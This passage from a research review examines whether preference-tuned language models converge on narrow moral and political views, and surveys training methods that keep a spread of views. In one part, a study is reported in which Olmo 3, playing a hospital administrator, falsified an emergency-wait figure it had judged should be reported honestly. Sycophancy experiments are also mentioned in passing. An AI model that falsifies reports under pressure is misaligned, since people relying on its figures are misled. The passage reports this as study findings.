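With these examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model predicted the majority answers of different countries 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent when the examples came from real survey data. For Democrats, Republicans and Independents, it was right 81.9 percent of the time with these examples and 81.0 percent with the survey examples. Both kinds of example beat the label alone. The examples' consistency mattered as well as their accuracy. When the researchers scrambled the answers so that just as many were correct but they no longer fitted together, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points, which removed the whole benefit over the label alone on the country questions.

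Results improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. They improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, perhaps because Independents' opinions are less cohesive. The scoring counts only a group's most common answer as correct. A model that gave every Republican the group's most common answer would get a perfect score, so the method can represent a group's typical view more accurately while hiding disagreement within the group.

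### Who has to ask

Steerability makes up for a narrow default when users know which perspective they want and ask for it. A student preparing for a debate can ask for the case against assisted dying, and a chaplain can ask how a Catholic teaching applies to a patient. The 98/2 default hardly matters here if the model follows the instruction faithfully. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be a useful fallback if context can override it. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with meat or dairy until it learns the user is vegan.

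In most deployments, however, nobody tells the model which principle to apply. Suppose one user in ten states a view on assisted dying, with 60 percent of them in favor and 40 percent against, like the public. Suppose also that the model always follows a stated view and otherwise supports assisted dying in 98 percent of its replies. Then 94 percent of all replies still support it, so even perfect steerability barely changes what the public as a whole reads.

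The people who would gain most from another perspective may be the least able to request it. Someone who has never heard the argument that legalizing assisted dying puts pressure on disabled people won't think to ask for it. A model could infer the user's beliefs from the conversation, but it might then repeat those beliefs back, as models did in the sycophancy experiments.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts one-sided coverage of a contested question as bias unless the user asked for one side. It also counts refusing a political request without good reason as bias. To meet this standard, a model must present a range of views by default and still be able to argue a single side when asked.

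Operators can sometimes supply that broader default by steering the model with instructions. Anthropic, for example, gives Claude hidden instructions in its own app to try to represent several perspectives where moral consensus is lacking, and reports that such instructions can make a substantial difference. Users then see more than one view without having to ask. But the operator decides which questions count as contested, and businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to use the same instructions. Changing the default in the model itself requires a different training objective, such as the stance-distribution matching that Dierking and colleagues propose.

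## Whether the narrowing amounts to one ethical outlook

Most people never tell an assistant which moral perspective to take, so they get its default answer. Someone who dislikes that answer can try a competitor's model, but this helps only if the competitor's default is different. If all the leading models gave the same concentrated answers, and those answers added up to one moral position, a few companies would be spreading a single ethical outlook to everyone who asked for advice. That worry combines four claims, and each needs its own test:

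1. Concentration: a model gives nearly the same answer to a question every time.
2. Agreement: different models give the same answer.
3. Coherence: a model's answers fit together across related questions and across different wordings of one question.
4. Content: the answers match a recognisable moral theory or political position.

Tuned models often pass the first test, as the comparisons with human disagreement showed, but that doesn't mean they pass any of the others. Suppose one company's model answers yes to assisted dying 98 times in 100 and another company's answers no 98 times in 100. Both models' answers are as concentrated as those of the invented tuned model, but they contradict each other in 96 percent of paired replies. Two models that both answer yes 98 times in 100 agree, but they fail the coherence test if their answers switch to no when the question mentions "ending a life"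 instead of "helping someone to die". And a model whose answers opposed every change in the law, liberal or conservative, would be concentrated and consistent without fitting any party or standard moral theory.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of a common outlook than it seems. Suppose two companies each hire 40 raters at random from a public that splits 60/40 in favour of assisted dying, and each tunes its model strongly enough that it almost always gives its raters' majority view. Leaving out ties, the two models will favour the same side about 85 percent of the time, even though the companies shared no data, staff or philosophy.

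### Agreement between models

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues compared 28 models' answers to the 680 of their scenarios where neither option was clearly better. Most models had no clear preference, but a few, nearly all of them large commercial models, did, and on average chose one action about 80 percent of the time. Four of these were especially alike: OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2. The correlation between any two of them was at least 0.75, while their correlations with a second group, made up of open models and two from AI21 Labs, were at most 0.28.

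All four leaned strongly towards refusing when the terminally ill mother asked her child for help with suicide. That doesn't show whether they would favor legalization, since someone can support changing the law and still refuse to break the current one.

More recent models also agree on short cases with a fairly clear answer. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict in 91 percent of pairwise comparisons, and the human judges did so in 88 percent. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which put six well-known dilemmas to a range of models, suggests that the choice of cases can matter more than the choice of model. Nearly all the models chose to break a rule in three of the dilemmas, including the runaway trolley, and nearly all followed the rule in a fourth. Responses were split only on the other two.

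The broadest claim of convergence concerns open-ended requests, most of them creative. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies per request from each model. The average similarity in meaning between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Replies to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, so the models look very similar.

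Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two replies to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Even when two replies to one request expressed different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range for replies from different models. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence survived this stricter test. But neither study has usable human replies for comparison. About 80 percent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected mention a river, an image people have used since ancient Greece, so human writers might converge on it too. A high similarity score would mean even less on moral questions, because text similarity is a poor guide to stance.

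The strongest evidence of disagreement comes from requests that set two good values against each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated about 300,000 of these. In one, a user who is about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers scored twelve models' replies from 0 to 6 on how strongly they favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. For many values, the models' priorities varied by developer. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritise efficiency.

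These figures overstate everyday disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues rewrote many requests to make them harder and favoured scenarios that divided the models. Each model also had only one score per value in each scenario, so some of the divergence may be chance variation between replies. And many of the conflicts are more about how to do a task than about what is morally right. Still, if the models all ranked values the same way, their responses would not have differed by company.

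The leading models therefore pass the agreement test only partly. They mostly agree on questions where people agree, and they show some sign of agreeing on harder dilemmas, but they diverge on a large share of requests that force a trade-off between values.

### Political positions

Political questions allow a finer comparison because parties and voters have taken positions on them. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find matching candidates, then compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. All the models fell within one narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre. Their position did not depend detectably on whether they were Chinese or Western, or on whether their weights were public. Flagship models from 19 families, one per family, had an average agreement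 score of 92.3 percent with one another, compared with 88.6 percent among politicians from the same party.

Greater agreement among models than within a political party would be good evidence of a shared outlook, but the score squares the differences between answers, so disagreement between moderate answers lowers it much less. Two respondents who answer "rather yes" and "rather no" score 75 percent on a question, while two who answer "yes" and "no" score zero, although both pairs disagree about the proposal. If models choose the moderate options more often than politicians do, they will look more united even if they disagree just as often.

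Barmettler then had flagship models vote on 48 proposals from real Swiss referendums, using the official summaries that voters receive. The lean to the left disappeared. On the questionnaire, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. The switch from four answer options to two may account for part of this. The models could also have remembered the results, since GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals, and most of the referendums took place long before its release.

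The models were also less united on the referendums. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, while the others did not differ significantly from an even split. A model that voted yes on exactly half must have disagreed with Grok on at least 21 proposals. Grok and Mistral's model rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, much like the invented model that opposes every change in the law.

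In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, researchers in Sweden had six models write essays, speeches and social media posts on 107 issues before the 2026 election. Another model rated each text from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to +2 (only arguments in favour). The table shows how each model's average ratings compare with those of the other five.

| Model | Average correlation with the other models | Average difference in rating |
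|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Gemini | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Mistral | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Grok | 0.63 | 0.35 |

GPT differed mainly by writing balanced texts, which were the most common kind it wrote on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok differed in the positions it took, especially on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

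Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented the results as evidence that most models sit in the middle of Swedish politics. The Social Democrats were nominally the closest party to all six models, though no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. But the models' middle position partly reflects how the study measured distance. It coded every party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that always wrote balanced text would score 0 and be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the reported distances fall in that range.

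Models can agree with each other without holding a consistent position, as two of the gender issues show. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. They also leaned towards imprisoning children (+0.63). This is probably because many of the writing tasks invite arguments in favour of whatever proposal they name, an objection that *Templated or fully synthetic?* raises against this kind of test. Since every model received the same tasks, the differences between models are more trustworthy than their absolute positions. Only Grok took a consistent side on the two gender issues, opposing the third gender (−0.46) and strongly supporting the repeal (+1.92).

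Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's answers with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own political views. The comparison can't show that this is the cause, and Grok's position is less clear than the Swedish results suggest. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-playing test, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not distinguishable from zero. On the Swiss questionnaire, Grok fell in the same left-of-centre cluster as every other model.

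Grok has also changed between releases. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users discussed abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July. The average stance score moved from 9.2 to 4.4 with strongly liberal users, although these averages come from 34 and 44 replies. It was 5.05 both times with moderately liberal users.

Most models lean mildly left on questionnaires, but this lean doesn't reliably carry over to other tasks. On moral and cultural surveys, models' default answers are often closest to those of the United States and other English-speaking, historically Protestant countries, according to the review in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026). Even so, a model's answers can differ widely from those of the population they most resemble, as the 2023 comparison of an Anthropic model with different countries showed.

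### Moral theories and moral foundations

A model could also have an ethical outlook that doesn't match any party. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 other models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios from 2023. One option in each scenario breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50 percent, and for most developers the newer models followed the rules more firmly than the older ones. Many models in 2023 had wavered on these scenarios, so newer models have become more decisive, mostly in the same direction. This is better evidence of a shared moral tendency than the political results are.

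It is less clear that the tendency is respect for moral rules. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The rule-following option is to refuse, but a model that simply avoids drastic action would also refuse.

A pure rule-follower would also ignore changes to the story that leave the rule intact. Sauter and Schirmer tested three such changes: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, and turning a stranger into a relative. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. That increase is too small to change the usual choice of a model that started below 25 percent on a typical scenario, so these models don't behave as if only consequences count.

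The models responded most, on average, when the benefits were explicit, while the 132 people surveyed on 20 scenarios responded most when the victim was a relative. A model's agreement with people on the original scenarios was also a poor predictor of whether it would respond to these changes as people do.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of earlier work, concludes that models generally have a rationalist, consequentialist profile that puts a high value on avoiding harm and on fairness. It adds that such test results need not reflect stable moral beliefs. Consequentialism is hard to reconcile with the rule-following that Sauter and Schirmer found, though the models and tests differ. A model that refuses to kill in one test and endorses saving the greater number in another may not follow either theory.

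*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) estimated 2024 models' ideal answers to five questions, including whether it is acceptable to put a few people at risk to save many. For the seven most consistent models, these estimates ranged from 2.2 to 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 2.5 is neutral. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards accepting the risk. Answers this close to neutral don't show that a model holds a particular moral theory.

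Moral Foundations Theory can describe models' moral concerns without assigning them an ethical theory. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models whether a witness should report a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative. Words about care and harm were the most prominent overall. When asked what is right, the models also consistently stressed fairness in their reasons. When asked to predict what people would do, they wrote more about loyalty, especially if the culprit was a friend or relative. The models can therefore describe loyalty as a motive while giving it little weight in their own verdicts. The method is crude because it counts words from a dictionary in which "right" and "theft" both count towards fairness.

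Overall, the models' answers show caution, rule-following and concern about harm and fairness. Many moral theories would endorse most of this, so the models don't pass the content test if it requires one particular theory.

### Whether the answers fit together

The shifts that Sauter and Schirmer found are not signs of incoherence, because a person with a moral outlook can change a verdict when the facts change. Making the victim a relative might matter morally, but changing the order of the instructions should not.

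Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who found that retelling a Reddit conflict from another point of view changed about a quarter of verdicts, also varied the instructions without changing the story. Rearranging the request for a verdict and an explanation, such as by putting the explanation first, produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time. They then sent some stories with no instructions and sorted the models' free-form advice into the same categories. Models gave the same verdict on a story under all three kinds of prompt in only 35.7 percent of cases. The sample contained equal numbers of each type of verdict, so it probably included more borderline cases than the forum does, and sorting free-form advice adds some error.

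A model's answers can also depend on the language it is using. When Barmettler presented the Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98 percent of proposals, while Mistral's model did so on 50 percent. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the language of a dilemma from the language in which a model explains its verdict. Across English and Chinese, the language of the explanation accounted for about twice as much variation in the verdicts as the language of the dilemma. A bilingual user could therefore ask a question in English and get different moral advice depending on the language of the reply.

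Seror tested coherence across questions with a method from economics. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one combination of answers to the five questions from a list that changed every time. The choices are coherent if one fixed set of preferences could explain them all. For instance, a model that picks A when B is available shouldn't later pick B when A is available, or reach the same contradiction through a chain of other choices. Of 39 models, seven were more consistent than 95 percent of simulated random choosers. About two would pass by luck, so some models had fairly stable preferences, but 30 of the 39 failed even a weaker test set at 90 percent. Even among the seven, when choices from two models were mixed, the same preferences could explain only 24 to 48 percent of the mixed samples.

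Consistency varies a great deal between models, and GPT-5.4 hardly changed its votes between languages. But most models that researchers have tested this way fail the third test on at least one kind of variation.

### Judging an act wrong and choosing it anyway

An outlook should also guide what a model does. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) presented each scenario twice, first asking the model to judge what someone else should do and then having it act as that person. In one scenario, a hospital administrator will lose a bonus, and perhaps her job, if the average emergency wait exceeds 30 minutes. The true average is 38. Olmo 3 judged that she should report 38, but when it played the administrator, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

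The main comparison covers scenarios in which the pressure had some effect on Olmo 3's choices. In 19 percent of these scenarios, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong, compared with 10 percent when the temptation was absent. The uncertainty range for this difference reaches zero. A finer measure, based on the probabilities of the answer letters, gave a smaller but clearer difference of about 5 percentage points. The model reasoned before judging but had to choose an action immediately, which helps explain why it sometimes acted against its judgment even without the temptation.

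Of five tuned models, only Olmo 3 and Meta's version of Llama 3.1 had a detectable gap. Tulu 3, which a different developer built from the same Llama base model, did not. Reasoning about the stakes first reduced the gap in both models. But in scenarios where obeying a written rule would hurt an absent third party, reasoning also moved Olmo 3 towards obeying the rule. A model can therefore follow its given rule more consistently without getting better at protecting people.

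The whistleblower study found no such gap between judgment and choice. Its six models usually judged that reporting the crime was right, with median rates above 90 percent, and usually said yes when asked "Do you report it?", though they predicted that people would report far less often. The models had nothing to gain by staying silent, so this was a weaker test of whether they act on their judgments under pressure. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found a looser connection between reasons and choices. All the models' explanations appealed to social contracts or universal principles, the highest stages in the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, but the type of principle didn't reliably predict whether the model would break the rule.

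### Where the agreement comes from

Preference tuning could produce similar answers if companies hired similar raters or gave them similar guidelines. But the models also learned from much of the same internet text, and base models already contain moral distinctions that people would recognise. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the activations, or internal numbers, of 14 base and tuned models. They gave each model short scenarios about one moral foundation, such as care, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction that represents care inside the model.

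These directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, although the models had not seen the labels. Adding a direction to a model's activations as it ran changed its moral judgments in predictable ways, so the directions affect answers. The structure arises during pretraining, and post-training selectively alters it. Shared pretraining text could therefore explain why models from different companies draw similar moral distinctions. But a model can represent loyalty clearly and still give it little weight, so this finding doesn't explain why the models' verdicts agree.

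The 2023 results suggest that post-training has more influence on the verdicts. The four commercial models agreed strongly with one another and hardly at all with open models that had no preference tuning. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that preference tuning was the reason, though the two groups also differed in size and in other training. Earlier work that Barmettler cites found that instruction tuning moved models to the left from near the centre. Another possibility, suggested by Jiang and colleagues, is that models resemble one another because developers share data or train on text that other models wrote.

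To separate these causes, researchers would have to measure agreement on the same moral questions among base models and then among their tuned versions. If the base models agreed as much as the tuned ones, the shared training text would be enough to explain the agreement. The studies of deployed assistants compared only tuned models.

### The case for a shared outlook and the case against

One argument for a shared outlook is that many independent developers have produced models with very similar opinions. Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to the Swiss questionnaire, and newer models from several companies have moved towards the same cautious, rule-following choices. Most people don't have a complete moral theory either, and their answers also change with the framing of a question. It would be unreasonable to demand more coherence from a model than from a person before saying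 that it has an outlook. Users could also be affected even if the models have no underlying moral theory, because a second assistant will often repeat the first one's advice.

Models that shared one ethical outlook should agree on referendums as well as questionnaires, and in several languages as well as one, but their agreement often weakens when the task or language changes. On the Swedish gender issues, five models supported proposals that point in opposite directions. One company's model can also differ from the others on contested issues, as Grok does, and different post-training can change whether a model acts on its own judgments, as it did with the two versions of Llama.

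The second case is stronger if "outlook" means a set of principles from which we could predict a model's answers. Most of the models avoid drastic action, usually side with the rule, and lean mildly to the left on questionnaires. These shared tendencies are enough to make some views rare across several assistants at once, but they would not let us predict how a particular model will answer the assisted-dying question.

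## Training objectives that keep the spread of views

The ordinary preference-tuning objective does not set how often each view should appear, so a view that scores slightly lower can almost vanish. Several research groups have changed the objective to test whether a model can learn from raters without losing the minority's answer.

### Choosing the mix of views in advance

Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify the mix. For a question such as assisted dying, the developer writes down a target q, the share of replies that should express each view. If p is the mix in the model's actual replies, training seeks the model π that maximises

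average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) − μ · KL(p ‖ q)

The first two terms are the ordinary objective. The third charges the model for departing from the target, and its weight μ sets the price. (The paper writes the weights as 1/β and 1/η.) The exact solution is a compromise between the target and the mix p_R that ordinary tuning would have produced:

p(view) ∝ p_R(view)^(1−α) · q(view)^α, where α = μ / (λ + μ)

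In the running example, ordinary tuning at λ = 0.1 turns a 60/40 split among raters into odds of 57.7 to 1. Suppose the developer sets a target of 60/40, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

| Weight on the target, μ | α | Yes / no after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98 / 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 90 / 10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 68 / 32 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 61 / 39 |

The new term also limits how much a small λ can reduce the spread of views. With μ fixed at 1, the split in the example approaches 69/31 as λ shrinks, instead of unanimity. With a weak penalty of μ = 0.1, it approaches 99/1.

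Dierking and colleagues prove that the target changes how often each view appears but not the relative frequency of the replies within a view. Moving the model from 98% "yes" and 2% "no" to 60% and 40% multiplies the probability of every "no" reply by 20 and of every "yes" reply by about 0.61. If ordinary tuning had made a well-argued case against assisted dying ten times as likely as a rambling one, it would still be ten times as likely after the change. A developer can therefore train hard against clumsy writing without making the model's position more one-sided, which isn't possible with a single weight λ.

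The practical version, called stance-distribution matching (SDM), relies on AI judges. One judge decides which prompts bear on the chosen disagreement, and another places each reply on a seven-point scale between the two sides. A program keeps a running tally of recent placements and adds a bonus to the reward of each reply:

bonus = μ · [log q(s) − log p̂(s)]

Here s is the reply's stance and p̂(s) is that stance's share of recent replies. On a simplified two-point scale with μ = 1, if 2 percent of recent replies were "no" and the target is 40 percent, a new "no" receives a bonus of 3.0 and a new "yes" receives a penalty of 0.49.

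The tally pools all the relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each one separately would take many replies. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always answering yes to six questions about the end of life and always answering no to four others. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled mix is what matters once a model is in use. But if assisted dying were one of the six, everyone who asked about it would get the same answer. The proofs don't cover this pooled version.

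The evidence for SDM so far comes from two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each run, a reward model gave higher rewards to answers at one end of a Hofstede cultural dimension, while SDM pushed the answers on another dimension toward a target distribution in which opinion was divided. In one run, the model's default probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent during training. On the other dimension, which concerns hierarchy, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24.

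The other run was less successful. The divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. Many of the questions involved both dimensions, so the reward and the target partly conflicted. In both runs, the same judge supplied the training signal and measured the final mix. Dierking and colleagues also compared the final mix with the starting model's, not with that of a copy trained without the penalty. No one has yet tested whether SDM preserves a model's ability to argue either side on request.

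### Reproducing the raters' split

A developer who doesn't want to choose a target could use the raters' own split. Xiao and colleagues do this by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises

average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The second part averages out to the entropy of the model's answers. For a yes/no question, the sum is largest when the log-odds of "yes" equal the reward gap. If 60 percent of raters choose yes, the gap is ln 1.5, so the model answers yes 60 percent of the time, regardless of how it answered before tuning. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based only on the prompt and an answer's own probability reproduces the raters' split, apart from versions with added terms that don't affect the optimum. The weight on the entropy has to be exactly 1. At 0.1, the model would again say yes 98 percent of the time.

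Without the KL penalty, nothing keeps the model close to ordinary language. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the reward model has never learned to score them reliably. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, the output barely resembled human text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, the difference was much smaller (7.15 against 5.48).

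They fixed this with a conditional version, which keeps the entropy bonus for text that resembles natural language and heavily penalises everything else. This version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did. The KL divergence was 1.57 instead of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 instead of 1.16 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of about 29 and 41 percent.

But matching probabilities text by text doesn't guarantee the right split between positions. Suppose each reply in favour of assisted dying should be 1.5 times as likely as each reply against it, but there are three times as many ways to word the case against. The total odds of a reply in favour are then 1.5 to 3, so only a third of the model's replies are in favour. SDM avoids this because its penalty applies to the position, however many wordings it has.

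The method also copies whatever the ratings contain, including the raters' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues therefore require the model to match the ratings only on prompts where no single answer is correct, so someone has to decide which prompts those are.

### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward models. They aim for *pairwise calibration*, meaning that for any two replies, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher should equal the share of people who prefer it. They measure error as the average squared difference between the two shares. If 60% of people prefer a reply that supports assisted dying to one that opposes it, then three of five equally weighted reward models should score the supporting reply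 higher, and two should score the opposing reply higher.

The developer then tunes a separate language model on each reward model. For each question, the system can show an answer from every model (Overton pluralism), choose the model that fits a user's stated preference (steerable pluralism), or pick one at random according to the weights (distributional pluralism). Random choice keeps a spread of views even if each model is narrow. If three of five equally weighted models answer yes 98 percent of the time and the other two answer no 98 percent of the time, the system answers yes 59.6 percent of the time.

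Halpern and colleagues prove that a modest number of reward models is enough, and that this number grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted squared error. If 25 reward models each copied the preferences of one randomly chosen rater, the expected squared error would be at most 0.25/25, or 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they add reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error.

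In the experiments, the resulting sets of reward models had a lower error than the best possible single ranking of replies. A single ranking is easy to beat on divided questions because it must side entirely with one reply. If people split 60/40 between two replies, its squared error is at least 0.16. Calibration is measured on the reward models' rankings, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that the tuned language models will express views in the same proportions.

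The method doesn't require a record of which rater made which choice. This protects privacy and avoids sorting people into fixed groups, but it discards information. If 60 percent of people support assisted dying and 60 percent support a higher minimum wage, pooled data can't show whether they are the same people. One of the reward models might therefore combine opinions that hardly anyone holds together.

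Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views with a limited loss of calibration. Which views are removed depends on how the developer defines "extreme". If people split 90/10 along the same lines on every question, a reward model that represented the 10 percent would conflict with the views of the other 90 percent. A strict cut-off would remove that model, along with the minority view that the method was supposed to keep.

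An older system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), assigns the views to known communities instead. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) describes it as a set of separate language models that simulate different parts of the population, such as Democrats and Republicans, and a main model that combines their outputs using each group's share of the population. Jo objects that the result depends on every community model representing its community well, which is hard to test.

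### Training on people's own answers

The most direct way to match public opinion is to train a model on survey responses. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on data from the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each training example pairs a survey question and a description of a real respondent, including characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, with the answer that respondent chose. Because similar respondents chose different answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches the share of those respondents who chose it.

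They measured spread by dividing the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match by the chance that two people's answers match. In the running example, two members of the public match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and two replies from the tuned model match with probability 0.96, so the ratio is 1.85. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

Skobelev and colleagues started with four instruction-tuned models of up to 4 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make a model worse. The smallest Qwen model's ratio on the General Social Survey began near 1, rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning, and recovered only with more data.

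Fine-tuning also brought the models' opinions closer to people's, which matching the spread alone doesn't guarantee. The median total variation distance from people's answers was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning, depending on the model and survey, and between 0.06 and 0.11 after training on all the data. For respondents the researchers kept out of training and validation, it fell to between 0.19 and 0.28. Some of those comparisons use only five human answers, so part of the remaining distance is sampling error in the survey.

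More data can correct only some kinds of narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish error caused by having too few examples from error built into the objective, as in preference tuning. A larger dataset reduces only the first kind of error.

### How far the gains carry

Skobelev and colleagues included new people in their tests but no new questions, so their results do not show whether training on some questions improves the answers to others. This matters because people will ask a general assistant moral questions that are not in any survey.

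Jo tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and about 1,500 Pew questions, holding out 15 percent for the final test. Training used the full distribution of public answers to each question. On the unseen questions, fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13, close to the 0.12 on the training questions. Flattening the original model's answers with one well-chosen temperature reduced the distance only to 0.17, so added randomness doesn't explain all of the improvement.

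Jo trained copies of the model on one topic each, and nearly every copy also moved closer to the public's views on the other topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions.

The model trained on Pew questions became less accurate on most topics in a test of general knowledge. Its free-text replies showed no discernible change, even though the prompts included the death penalty and universal healthcare. Training a model to match the public's multiple-choice answers may therefore have little effect on the paragraphs that users read. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. This made its writing worse, and it cut off about one story in three and told jokes without punchlines.

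*Spectrum Tuning* uses a much broader mixture of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. The data include survey answers, individual preferences, interchangeable texts such as poems in one format, and random draws from known distributions. Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by answers from the same person or process in random order. The loss applies only to the answers. The model has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description when it predicts the first answer, then adjust to the answers it has already seen when it predicts later ones.

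The researchers then tested the models on datasets kept out of training, including the cross-national opinion questions assembled by Durmus and colleagues. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's answers, where a lower value means a closer match.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
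| Qwen3, 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three model families, models trained with Spectrum Tuning came closer to the target than their base versions in 10 of 21 comparisons, did not differ significantly in 10 and did worse in one. The base models put about half their probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put more than 90 percent on them.

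These models normally started from base weights, but starting from instruction-tuned weights gave the same average divergence (0.069), so further training could undo whatever ordinary post-training had done to the distribution. The data mattered as well as the format. Training on a small sample of tasks with one correct answer left a divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of the varied tasks in the same format.

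Spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models on general tests and worse than the instruction-tuned versions. They also often miss specific requirements, such as a word limit, so they are not ready to use as assistants. The paper raises the possibility that giving the best single chat reply and giving a faithful spread of replies conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each.

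### When reward maximisation does as well

Methods that preserve variety don't always score higher, even on moral questions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, expected them to, because moral dilemmas often have several defensible answers. They tested the idea on MoReBench, a benchmark in which people wrote detailed scoring criteria for each dilemma. The reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria that a reply meets, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones:

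r = (weight of good criteria met / total weight of good criteria) − (weight of bad criteria met / total weight of bad criteria)

The study compared four reward-maximising methods with FlowRL, which trains a model to give each reply a probability proportional to exp(b · r), where r is the reply's reward and b is a constant. The table shows the average score of eight replies. "Public" dilemmas come from realistic situations, while "theory" dilemmas ask the model to reason within a given ethical theory.

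| Method | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
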